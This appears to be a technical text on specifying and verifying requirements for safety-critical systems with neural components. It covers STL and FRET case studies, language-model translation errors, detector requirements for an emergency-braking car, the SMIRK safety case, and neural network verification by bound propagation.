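Signal temporal logic (STL) describes quantities that vary continuously, such as distance and speed. Its basic statements compare a function of the signals with zero, as in f(x(t)) ≥ 0. Engineers combine these with "not", "and" and a timed "until". The formula φ U[a,b] ψ means that ψ becomes true at some moment between a and b seconds from now, and that φ holds until then. The other operators follow from it:

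F[a,b] φ = true U[a,b] φ

G[a,b] φ = ¬F[a,b] ¬φ

With d for the reported distance to the nearest pedestrian, D for the threshold and a for the car's deceleration, the braking requirement could read:

G(d(t) ≤ D ⟹ F[0,0.5] a(t) ≥ 1)

To express "braking shall start" in STL, the engineer must choose a measurable quantity. Here it is a deceleration of at least 1 metre per second squared, but "start" could also mean the moment when the controller sends its command. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up pressure, a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres between the two moments. The engineer must also decide what value d has when the network detects no pedestrian. If it is infinity, the requirement to brake stops applying as soon as the network loses track of a pedestrian.

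This formula uses the condition and not its onset. An onset takes a longer formula, because continuous time has no "next" moment.

STL's strength is that a tool can evaluate a formula directly on a recorded or simulated drive and compute a robustness score, which shows by how much the drive passed or failed. Checking whether STL requirements contradict each other is much harder. Lorch and colleagues found that tools for analysing requirements rarely support logics of this kind, and they cite the amount of computation needed as an obstacle.

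### Realizability

Several of these tools check whether requirements are realizable. Requirements are realizable if some component could meet all of them, whatever the environment does, using only the inputs it has received so far. A requirement to brake half a second before a pedestrian steps into the road is not realizable, even though an engineer could tell from a recording exactly when the car should have braked.

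Here is a less obvious case:

- When a pedestrian is reported within the threshold distance, braking shall start within 0.5 seconds.
- While another vehicle is less than 5 metres behind, the car shall not brake.

A drive without pedestrians satisfies both requirements, so Lorch and colleagues would call the pair consistent, in a weaker sense than the one used in the previous section. Even when a pedestrian appears with a vehicle close behind, the requirements do not conflict immediately, because the controller can wait for the vehicle to drop back. But if the vehicle stays within 5 metres for the whole half second, any controller must violate one of them, so the pair is unrealizable.

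An engineer can repair a conflicting set of requirements by giving one requirement priority or by assuming that the situation in which they conflict never occurs. The assumption would pass the tool's check but not protect anyone, since drivers do follow too closely. Spectra, a specification language with its own tools, helps by finding a smallest set of conflicting requirements and a strategy by which the environment can force a violation. It also proposes assumptions that would make the requirements realizable, but someone has to judge whether those assumptions are true.

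### What happened when people used FRET

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021), in *FRETting about Requirements*, worked with an aerospace company on an aircraft engine controller. Over ten months of monthly meetings, they turned 14 English requirements and 20 test cases into 42 FRETISH requirements. They learned that "under sensor faults" meant that a reading deviates too far from its nominal value or is missing, and that "while tracking pilot commands" also had a precise meaning that nobody had written down. Much of the added detail came from conversation rather than existing documents. The company said FRET was useful because it "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the English.

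However, one test case still seems not to match its formal requirement. The test case describes a sensor that deviates by *at most* R percent, while the requirement applies when the reading differs by *more than* R, and treats R as a fixed amount rather than a percentage. Both are well formed, so a syntax check would not catch the mismatch.

*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reviews this project and three others. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) formalises requirements for a robot that helps people dress. The table covers all five projects.

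| System | Starting point | FRETISH requirements | Hard or impossible to express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine controller | 14 requirements, 20 test cases | 42 | "For every sensor" |
| Lung ventilator | 142 requirements | 121 | Some requirements did not fit; changes of mode were awkward |
| Inspection rover | Hazard analysis | 28 | "For every" or "there exists", in 7 requirements |
| Robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages | Model of an existing system | 20 | None reported |
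| Dressing robot | 146 requirements | 117 | Links between terms, such as "correct" implying "valid" |

The missing quantifiers ("for every", "there exists") would also let an engineer write a requirement for the braking car that applies separately to each pedestrian, which would close the gap in the "upon" version.

In the four projects reviewed in 2025, 66 of the 211 FRETISH requirements used "eventually" or had no timing, which means the same. This is a weak guarantee for a safety function. The dressing robot's requirements were stricter, with about 70% using "immediately" or "before". To write them, the team had to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became 5 time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. FRET made it obvious that these values were missing but could not supply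 them, so they rest on one expert's experience in the laboratory.

Formalising also showed that some of the dressing robot's requirements were duplicates, which is why their number fell from 146 to 117. In one case, two different requirements were treated as duplicates. Under one English requirement, the robot had to listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and under the other, it had to stop the feedback when the user spoke. Both became the same FRETISH sentence, which covers only stopping the feedback.

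The realizability check then found a conflict between requirements. One required the robot to confirm ambiguous or risky commands immediately, while two others required it to use several modes of communication *before* confirming. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a correction but do not report whether it removed every conflict. The check also found errors at the first moment of operation in four of the six categories of requirement, because nobody had specified the robot's initial state. It timed out on several groups.

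These projects are good evidence that FRET exposes ambiguity, but none had a comparison group, so they do not show that it does so better than a careful review without the tool. Lorch and colleagues found no scientific usability study for any of the 59 tools. Many of the same researchers worked on several of the FRET projects, and Farrell later helped extend the tool.

### Requirements with probabilities

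No existing network meets a requirement that it shall *always* detect a pedestrian. If an engineer keeps this requirement, the product certainly violates its specification, but dropping it leaves no requirement on the network at all. Stating how often the network must succeed avoids both problems.

Mavridou and colleagues therefore added a probability field to FRETISH. They also added "whenever", and together the two changes raised the number of templates from 160 to 560. One of their examples comes from the aerospace company RTX, which is working on aircraft that taxi, take off and land autonomously. Conventional and learned sensors both feed the perception system. Whenever something intrudes on the runway, the detector must report it within 10 time steps with a probability above 0.9999. With q for the intrusion and r for the report, FRET produces:

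P≥1[G(q ⟹ P>0.9999[F≤10 r])]

The outer part means the rule applies at every moment, and the inner part allows the detector to fail in fewer than one case in 10,000.

Mavridou and colleagues place the inner probability after the condition, so that it applies only to the response. If it covered the whole sentence, the requirement would read "with a probability of at least 0.99, if a pedestrian appears, the network reports her". If pedestrians appeared on only 1% of drives, a network that never reports anyone would satisfy this requirement, because there is nobody to report on the other 99%.

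The probabilistic extension of FRET could express 334 of 391 probabilistic requirements (about 85%) from published work and from RTX. Most of the rest needed features that the original FRET also lacked, such as a time window that does not start at zero. The extension could express all 21 RTX requirements, but confirming that the formulas had the intended meaning took about 30 hours of discussion. One of the English versions gives the required probability as "greater than 0.99%", while the formal version has 0.9999, so someone testing against the English text could accept a detector that fails 99% of the time.

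The researchers also made mistakes. They compared their formulas with expected results on more than 7,000 random models and found that some formulas imposed no requirement if a mode never ended. They had overlooked this despite their experience with formal logic.

To check a probabilistic formula before deployment, a tool needs a model of the system with a probability for each transition, and the result is only as accurate as those probabilities. For a neural network, they have to come from data. FRET's realizability check also ignores probabilities in the requirements, so it treats "with a probability above 0.9" as "always".

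### Letting language models write the first draft

Translating hundreds of English requirements by hand is slow. A language model can do it in minutes, but published accuracy is uneven. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, a 2025 study, tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems without giving it examples. Only 49 of its formulas (44%) had the right meaning. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models probably do better, so the kind of error it made is more informative than its error rate.

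The typical error is a well-formed formula that means something else. A model asked to formalise the braking requirement might produce the second of these formulas instead of the first:

- **Intended:** G(p ⟹ F[0,0.5] b)
- **Wrong:** F[0,0.5](p ⟹ b)

The wrong formula uses the same symbols and the same number, but it covers only the first half second of the drive. If no pedestrian is present when the car starts, the car satisfies the formula whatever happens later. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that ChatGPT found all the expected readings for three of five ambiguous sentences, and that its main failure was attaching a time limit to the wrong moment. The test is very small, and the results depend on the prompt.

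The word "unless" also causes trouble. In the aerospace study, GPT-4o treated it as "if not" when the requirement meant "until". Suppose a car must hold its brakes unless the driver presses the accelerator. One press ends the obligation if "unless" means "until", but if it means "if not", the car must brake again as soon as the driver lifts her foot.

Automatic filters catch few of these errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a filter that rejects formulas that are syntactically invalid, unsatisfiable or trivially true. It missed 71.6% of the wrong formulas, because they were satisfiable and non-trivial but had the wrong meaning. In a sample of 100 missed formulas, the most frequent problem that can be named with confidence was confusion between variants of "until", at 28%. Wrong, missing or invented propositions made up another 17%.

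Translating the formula back into English makes errors easier to notice. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) automates this check by having a language model compare the back-translation with the original and withholding the formula if the match is poor. In one example, the back-translation placed the whole rule "between 3 and 12 time units from now". The model scored its time constraints 40 out of 100, and the system withheld the formula. However, because the judge is also a language model, it may miss the same errors as the translator.

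Structured English offers another safeguard. Mavridou and colleagues found in one of their projects that translating requirements into FRETISH, a structured English, and then into logic gave more accurate results than translating them directly into logic. They give no figures of their own, and the 18 to 43% improvement they cite comes from a study of translating program code. The approach is still sensible, because a pilot or a brake engineer can read the FRETISH sentence and object to it.

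### Which notation for which task

| Task | Suitable notation | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Specify a controller with many modes and on/off outputs | SCR or SpecTRM-RL tables | Handle deadlines explicitly |
| Turn existing English requirements into formal ones with domain experts | FRET | Never leave the timing field empty |
| Divide a system requirement between a network, a controller and actuators | Contracts | Check that the assumptions are true |
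| State how often a network must succeed | FRET with probabilities | Find out where the probabilities in the model come from |
| Judge recorded or simulated drives | STL | Check for conflicts between requirements by other means |

Most projects with a learned component will need more than one of these notations. For the braking car, a reasonable choice is a contract for each component, FRETISH for the controller's behaviour and STL for test drives. The same requirement then exists in several versions, which can come to mean different things. For example, an engineer might write the FRETISH version to apply when a condition first becomes true, but the STL version to apply whenever it is true. A simple precaution is to keep a few short example drives, such as one in which the car releases its brakes after a second, and check that each drive gets the same result under every version.

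## Deriving requirements for a learned component

The braking car's requirement concerns people on a road, but its detector only turns images into reports. To write a requirement for the detector, an engineer has to work out how early and how reliably it must report people for the car to stop in time.

### From stopping distance to detection distance

The car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Assume that the brakes slow it by 7 metres per second squared, which is reasonable on a dry road, and that 0.5 seconds pass between a detection and the start of braking. With v for the speed, t for the delay and a for the deceleration, the stopping distance is:

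d = vt + v²/2a = 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres

This is enough only if the detector reports the pedestrian in the first image. Suppose the camera takes ten images, or frames, a second, and the engineer allows the detector three frames to report the pedestrian. The car travels another 4.2 metres in those 0.3 seconds, so the detector must start looking for her when she is at least 24.9 metres away.

The component must also detect people to the side of the car's path. A car that does not brake covers 24.9 metres in 1.8 seconds, and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.7 metres in that time. The pedestrian can therefore be 2.7 metres outside the car's path when the three frames begin and still be in front of the car when it arrives. The controller described so far brakes only for people already in the path, so its requirement is also incomplete and needs to include predicting where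 people are going.

### Misses that come together

As with the probabilistic requirements in FRET, the detector's requirement has to state how many misses are acceptable. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. The chance that it misses her in all three depends on how the misses are related:

- **Independent misses:** 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one encounter in 8,000.
- **Fully correlated misses:** 0.05, or one encounter in 20, because a pedestrian missed in one frame is missed in all of them.

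Both detectors satisfy the requirement "miss no more than 5% of frames", but one fails 400 times as often as the other. Strong correlation between misses is plausible, since frames taken a tenth of a second apart show the same dark coat against the same dark hedge.

An engineer who does not know how correlated the detector's misses are also cannot translate the vehicle's safety target into a miss rate per frame. Suppose the target allows one failed encounter in 10,000 (an invented figure). The detector may miss 4.6% of frames if misses are independent, but only 0.01% if they are fully correlated. A longer window does not solve this. With five frames, the car needs 27.7 metres, and the failure rate falls to about three in ten million if misses are independent but is still one in 20 if they are fully correlated.

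The requirement should therefore apply to encounters instead of frames:

*In at least 99.99% of encounters within the operational design domain, the detector shall report the pedestrian in at least one of the three frames that begin when she is 24.9 metres away.*

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its detector missed the pedestrian in about 0.14% of frames within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about one in 50,000 five-frame sequences would have contained two or more misses. The actual figure was one in 760, about 70 times as many. All the images showed clear daylight. On real roads, low sun or a dirty lens can affect many frames in a row and would probably make misses cluster more.

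### Deriving the operational design domain

Every number in the braking calculation depends on an assumption about the world. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters:

| Assumption | What might happen instead | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| The car travels at 50 km/h | It travels at 60 km/h | 33.2 m |
| The brakes achieve 7 m/s² | The road is wet and they achieve 4 m/s² | 35.2 m |
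| The pedestrian does not approach the car | She walks towards it at 1.5 m/s | 29.1 m |

For each row, the engineer can either require detection at the longer distance, which makes the network's task harder, or exclude the condition from the operational design domain (ODD). If the condition is excluded, something else has to keep the car out of it. For example, excluding wet roads requires a way to tell that the road is wet and a rule for what the car does next.

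The calculation also assumes that the pedestrian is visible from 24.9 metres. If a child steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car would hit him at about 32 km/h even if a perfect detector reported him in the first frame. No requirement on the network can prevent this, and excluding streets with parked vans would leave few places to drive. But at 30 km/h the car needs only 11.6 metres to stop, including the three frames, so the requirement here should be on the component that chooses the speed.

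### What a SpecTRM-RL table can govern

No SpecTRM-RL specification for a neural network appears to have been published. The following table illustrates how one might look. It determines the value of a variable called Path and treats the detector as a black box that sends a message for each frame. "Confidence" means the highest confidence of any pedestrian reported in the braking zone, or zero if the detector reports none there.

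| Condition | Occupied | Uncertain | Clear | Cannot-be-determined | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message arrived in the last 0.3 seconds | T | T | T | T | F |
| Confidence is at least 85% | T | F | · | · | · |
| Confidence is at least 30% | · | T | F | F | · |
| A monitor reports that conditions are within the ODD | · | · | T | F | · |

Each column gives the condition for one value. The columns cover every combination and never overlap, so the table would pass the completeness and consistency checks described earlier.

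The table covers many of the failures that can occur around a network. If the camera cable comes loose, Path changes to Unknown after 0.3 seconds instead of staying at Clear. Path is also Unknown at startup, before the first message arrives. In fog, the absence of a detection does not count as evidence that the road is empty, but the car still responds to a pedestrian the detector reports. Output tables can then link each value to a command in each control mode: full braking for Occupied, gentle braking for Uncertain, and a warning and lower speed for the last two values.

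These values need the same care as the detection distance. For example, if messages stop just as a pedestrian comes within 24.9 metres, the car travels 4.2 metres before the timeout changes Path to Unknown. That uses up the whole allowance for detection, so a longer timeout would require a longer detection distance.

Suppose a child stands 20 metres ahead in good light, and the network reports on time in every frame that nobody is there. The table sets Path to Clear, exactly as written, so no check of the table would find a fault. The confidence rows do not help, because the network itself supplies the confidence value. To catch the error, the table would need a row such as "the image contains a pedestrian", which nobody knows how to define without using another network.

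### Concepts without a formal definition

*Toward Requirements Specification for Machine-Learned Components* uses "pedestrian" as its example of a concept that is hard to specify. A rule that defines pedestrians as upright figures with two legs excludes people in wheelchairs, and a looser rule includes statues.

A requirement can specify how two of a network's outputs should be related without specifying what either should be. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's either. A tool can check this without a definition of the object in the image.

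Hu and colleagues first measured how much change to an image people tolerate. About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they contained a car. Some images were originals, and others had one of eight alterations, such as artificial frost, blur or a change in brightness. The researchers measured the visible change on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for the point at which people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. For frost this was 0.84. The resulting requirement is that a network's accuracy on frosted images with a change of up to 0.84 must be at least as high as on the originals. A second version of the requirement compares the network's answers before and after the change, so it does not need correct labels.

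None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the drop in accuracy could be small. Random noise reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a well-known network, from 99.53% to 99.08%. The test is also stricter for networks than for people. People pass as long as any drop is too small to detect, while a network has to show with 95% confidence that there is no drop at all. A network whose true accuracy did not change would therefore fail at least 19 times out of 20. The comparison between networks is more useful. Some that ranked well on existing benchmarks did badly when the images covered the whole range that people tolerate.

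The requirement also sets no minimum accuracy, so an engineer would have to add one. In one of Hu and colleagues' small examples, a network passes even though it identifies only one image in three correctly, both before and after a change in brightness. The limits also depend on the images used. For small, low-resolution pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84, so a car maker would need to repeat the experiment with pedestrians and with images like those from its own camera.

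Another approach is to derive the specification from existing trusted software. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems (2024)* describes SpecTRA, a tool that runs trusted algorithms, groups their common behaviours and turns these into a specification for a network. It worked for networks that choose video quality and control internet traffic, and it revealed previously unknown weaknesses in them. The approach needs good conventional algorithms to use as a reference, which those tasks had but pedestrian detection lacks.

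### The data set as a specification

The training images implicitly contain part of the requirement, so engineers can write requirements for the images and their labels. They can check the images and labels, even though they cannot check the weights. *MLE.1 Machine Learning Requirements Analysis*, a process description from the vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE, treats these data requirements as part of the normal chain of requirements. Developers derive requirements for the network and its data from the software requirements, and record the links in both directions.

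Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements for SMIRK and linked them to the requirements for the detector. Some require the images to show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, at every angle, and at speeds from standing still to running at 15 km/h. Others require the box drawn around each pedestrian to contain the whole person and be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would. These are ordinary, testable requirements, but the detector requirement that limits misses in consecutive frames has no data requirement linked to it, although such misses are what prevent a car from stopping.

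Labels need rules for awkward cases too. If one annotator marks a pedestrian's reflection in a shop window and another does not, the network trains on contradictory labels. In *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) offer a template with separate entries for standard cases, edge cases and exceptions, such as images from outside the ODD. Those who need the labels and those who produce them first agree on the purpose, the list of classes and the quality checks.

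Such agreement is often missing, judging by earlier interviews that Peng and colleagues cite. Industry practitioners described unclear class definitions and guidelines that changed only in reaction to problems. A related study sorted the resulting mistakes into 18 types, including wrong classes, badly placed boxes and disagreement between annotators. Peng and colleagues compared their template with this list and concluded that the template addresses root causes of the errors. They call this evaluation preliminary, and it is much weaker evidence than a measured fall in labelling errors.

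Even perfect data do not determine what a network learns. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning (2024)* describes a way to use the vehicle's requirements directly in training. The detector runs with a simulator and a controller, and training rewards it partly according to whether the whole system obeys formal safety rules. Such a method could penalise missed detections that lead to collisions more than harmless ones. Engineers still have to find out after training how well the network learned.

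### Contracts on perception error

The 99.99% above limits how often the detector may fail, but an engineer designing the controller also needs to know how large an error can be. A perception contract gives this limit. For the braking car it might be:

*Whenever a pedestrian is between 10 and 40 metres ahead, the detector reports her at least once in any 0.3 seconds, and each reported distance is within 1.5 metres of the true distance.*

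The controller must now start braking at a reported distance of 26.4 metres, because a pedestrian who is really 24.9 metres away might appear 1.5 metres further away. As a result, the car will sometimes brake for someone who is 27.9 metres away. If the engineer can tighten the error limit to 0.5 metres, the threshold falls to 25.4 metres and the car brakes early less often.

The contract lets an engineer check the controller without considering images. If the controller is safe with every report that the contract allows, it is safe with any network that satisfies the contract. The engineer must then measure how often the real network does so. This requires knowing the pedestrians' true positions, which is easy in a simulator but takes extra instruments on a road. For SMIRK, the limit on position error was 50 centimetres, and the largest error in the final tests was 12.8 centimetres.

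A contract of this kind cannot cover false alarms, because there is no true distance to compare the estimate with. False alarms need a separate clause that limits how often the detector reports a person who is not there.

### Open-ended surroundings

A specification for the altitude switch could list every input because the switch had only three altimeters and a few buttons, but nobody can list everything that may appear on a street. An operational design domain (ODD) narrows the problem, but someone still has to discover which conditions belong in it.

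Bennaceur and colleagues derive requirements through a cycle, called REAL, of finding failures and revising whatever caused them. An engineer writes a grammar that lists the possible people, surroundings and behaviours. A search algorithm combines these into scenarios for a driving simulator and favours those that end in a collision, late braking or unnecessary braking. The engineer discards failures from outside the intended conditions and groups the rest into obstacles, which are conditions, such as "the pedestrian appears too small", that prevent the system from meeting a goal. For each obstacle, the engineer decides whether to change the data, the network, the rest of the system or the requirement itself.

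In their braking car, the detector at first did not find children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. They tried four repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger network | Average detection score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but late braking at short distances continued |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0%; successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
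| Further training on 50 examples of failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

The last repair uses the same thresholds as the SpecTRM-RL table above and needed no retraining, which is encouraging for requirements imposed on a network from outside. However, Bennaceur and colleagues do not report how often this rule causes unnecessary braking, and a 30% threshold could easily make it more frequent.

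Their explanation for the larger network's failure is doubtful. They attribute the late braking to slower processing, which took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62, but a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. Some other problem probably contributed to the late braking.

The experiments also had few runs, with only five for each type of pedestrian in the original fog experiment. If the test after retraining was the same size, five successes out of five would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. Bennaceur and colleagues add that no stakeholders took part and that they did not compare REAL with an ordinary requirements process. The experiments show that the cycle can work on a simple example, but not whether it finds more problems than a competent team would find without it.

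The search also finds only failures that the grammar can describe. The reported experiments included no cyclists, dogs or people who fall over. An engineer can also hide any failure by excluding the conditions that cause it from the operational design domain (ODD), so someone should review each such change. Bennaceur and colleagues kept 50% fog inside the ODD because a car could plausibly encounter it.

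### Requirements that must survive retraining

When programmers change a line of ordinary software, they can use traceability to find which requirements to check again. Retraining a neural network can change every weight, so every requirement needs checking again. For example, further training on images of children might make the network worse at finding adults in dark coats.

Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, suggests a form of specification that makes it routine to check each new version of a learned component. It has a fixed set of test data, a list of measures such as accuracy and response time, and a threshold for each measure. A new version is acceptable if it meets every threshold, and the procedure must limit the probability of accepting a version that does not. Meeting that limit can require a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that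 a detector fails in no more than one encounter in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a failure, and must start the count again if the detector is retrained.

A network can also stop meeting its requirement without changing. If electric scooters become common after training, the training data no longer matches the street. Alenezi therefore wants teams to update the test data and thresholds too. The test set is a second implicit specification because the thresholds cover only situations like those in it. A team that forgets to include scooters in the training data may also forget them in the test set.

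Deriving requirements for a learned component takes skills that requirements engineers have not traditionally needed. Alenezi summarises an interview study in which Vogelsang and Borg found that requirements for machine learning had to cover the training data, the data in operation and the model's behaviour. Analysts also had to judge what performance was achievable before promising it.

### SMIRK: from the vehicle to the detector

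SMIRK is the most complete public example of this derivation. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for learned components, and published the software, the data and the safety argument.

The derivation starts from a single requirement for the vehicle: SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Violating either half of this requirement creates a hazard. If the system misses a pedestrian, she may die, although the driver can still brake. If the system brakes for no reason, called ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver can do nothing about it.

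In this design, a radar finds an object and calculates the time until the car would hit it. If this is less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, called the safety cage, then compares the image with the training data and rejects anything unlike that data. If the detection passes, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The ODD is deliberately tiny. It consists of single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Simulated images came from 4,928 scenarios with people and 100 with simple shapes, such as cones and cubes. A separate team tested the detector on images that the developers had not used, with these results for three of the requirements:

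| Requirement | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with its safety cage meets all the requirements. However, they tested repeated misses (the last row) against a limit of 3%, while the written requirement allows only 1%. Under the 1% limit, neither version meets all the requirements, because the detector alone produces too many false detections and the version with the cage has too many repeated misses.

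The safety cage caused most of the misses. Adding it raised the number of images with a missed woman from 74 to 87, and the number with a missed man from 54 to 2,600. The only man in these tests was a construction worker, and the training images contained no construction workers. The data set as a whole included every type of pedestrian, as required, but the developers had divided the types between training and testing. The cage rejected input that did not resemble the training data, as it was required to do. In operation, it also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single mistake about a pedestrian becomes a miss in every later frame. This is the fully correlated case from the braking calculation.

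Borg and colleagues checked the four-second limit against braking distances, but they adapted the performance figures, such as the 7% limit on misses, from AMLAS and earlier research rather than calculating them from an acceptable risk of collision. This weakens the connection between the vehicle's requirements and the detector's. If misses were fully correlated, a detector that just met the 7% limit would miss one pedestrian in 14.

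The full system then drove through 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. It braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. It also never braked for the simple shapes, but real roads have bins, posters and statues, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator offers little variety in objects other than pedestrians.

In the two collisions the pedestrian started only 15 and 20 metres from the car, so full avoidance may have been impossible. The 20-metre case is still odd, because the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting the pedestrian, who was running towards it. Even after half a second's delay, braking at 7 metres per second squared should have reduced the speed by about 4 metres per second. Borg and colleagues recorded no delay between the radar's first warning and the brakes, but their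 measurement would not show whether the warning itself was late. The radar lies outside the requirements for the learned component.

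## Proving properties of a neural network on its own

Borg and colleagues judged SMIRK's detector by its results on a fixed set of images, which don't show how it would respond to any other image. A network verifier covers every input in a stated range. It tries to prove that the output stays acceptable throughout the range or to find a counterexample, an input that produces an unacceptable output. This is called open-loop verification because it leaves out the car and the road.

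### From a requirement to a query

Suppose a neural network replaces the car's braking controller. It takes the reported distance d to the pedestrian in metres and the car's speed v in metres per second, and outputs a braking command b between 0 (none) and 1 (full). One requirement is that b shall be at least 0.9 whenever the pedestrian is within 24.9 metres and the speed is between 10 and 13.9. To check this, the engineer describes a violation:

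0 ≤ d ≤ 24.9, 10 ≤ v ≤ 13.9, b < 0.9

This query consists of bounds on the inputs and a forbidden condition on the output, and the verifier searches for values of d and v that satisfy both. If it finds some, it reports "sat" (satisfiable) and prints them, which means that the network violates the requirement. If it proves that none exist, it reports "unsat", and the requirement holds for this network.

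The verifier needs two files. One holds the trained network, usually in a standard format called ONNX, and the other holds the query in a format called VNN-LIB. The proof applies only to the weights in the first file.

### Which properties express a safety requirement

Most queries express one of three types of property:

| Property | Example for the car | Status |
|---|---|---|
| If-then range | If the pedestrian is within 24.9 m, the braking command is at least 0.9 | A safety requirement, if the inputs are physical quantities |
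| Monotonicity | At the same speed, the network never brakes less for a nearer pedestrian | A sensible requirement, but a network that never brakes satisfies it |
| Local robustness | The detector still finds the pedestrian in one given image after any tiny change to its pixels | A proxy |

Local robustness has an exact definition. Let x⁰ be an image, c its correct class and fᵢ(x) the network's score for class i. The network is robust at x⁰ with radius ε if:

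|xⱼ − x⁰ⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j ⟹ f_c(x) > fᵢ(x) for every other class i

A common choice of ε is 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. A proof for this ε covers a huge number of images, but they all look the same to a person. It does not cover the next pedestrian, or even the same pedestrian in the next frame, when the car is 1.4 metres closer. Robustness also does not imply accuracy, since a network that labels every image "pedestrian" would be perfectly robust.

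Researchers have tried to make the permitted changes more realistic. A set of queries called MetaRoom covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLO and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. This is close to what the braking car needs from its detector in a single frame, but the proof still starts from one given image.

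A counterexample to local robustness is more informative than a proof. If an invisible change to an image makes a pedestrian detector miss someone, sensor noise might do the same.

### A proof by hand

A toy network shows how verifiers work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, a threshold function used in many networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The property to prove is y ≤ 1, so the query is whether any input gives y > 1.

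The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which passes a range through the network one step at a time:

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁.
2. After ReLU, each term lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The bound y ≤ 2 is correct, but it neither proves nor disproves the property. y could reach 2 only if both differences equaled 1 at the same time, which is impossible because one is the negative of the other. The method allows for this case because it treats the two terms as unrelated.

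Splitting the problem into two cases recovers the connection:

- **x₁ ≥ x₂:** the second term is 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- **x₁ < x₂:** the first term is 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is at most 1.

The cases cover every input, so the property holds. In this procedure, called branch and bound, a verifier computes bounds, splits the problem if they are inconclusive, and repeats this for each part. It can also split the input ranges. Splitting both of the toy network's ranges at 0.5 gives four boxes, and simple intervals are enough to prove y ≤ 1 in each.

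Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both terms by their lines gives:

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

Linear bound propagation tracks how each value depends on the inputs. Here, the inputs cancel, so the property follows without a split.

Linear bounds are not always enough either. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds x₁, but the line only shows that ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ is at most (1 − x₁ − x₂)/2, which is 0.5 when both inputs are 0. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ again gives a proof, because the difference is −x₂ if x₁ ≥ x₂ and −x₁ otherwise, and neither is ever positive. The most successful verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting and use graphics processors to calculate many cases at once.

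### Soundness, completeness and cost

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. Completeness means something different for a specification. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, as the toy network shows. Branch and bound can be sound and complete for ReLU networks, because once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is a linear function, which exact methods can check.

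Proving properties of a network is difficult because there can be so many cases to check. Each ReLU whose input could have either sign may double the number of cases, so k such units can produce 2ᵏ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Splitting the input ranges works well for five inputs, but halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Deeper networks are also harder to verify, because loose bounds on one layer loosen the bounds on the next.

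The difficulty of a query depends on the range of inputs it covers as well as the size of the network. If a query on the toy network limits x₁ to between 0.8 and 1, and x₂ to between 0 and 0.2, then x₁ − x₂ is always positive and no case split is needed. A query over a narrow range can therefore be easy to check even on a large network.

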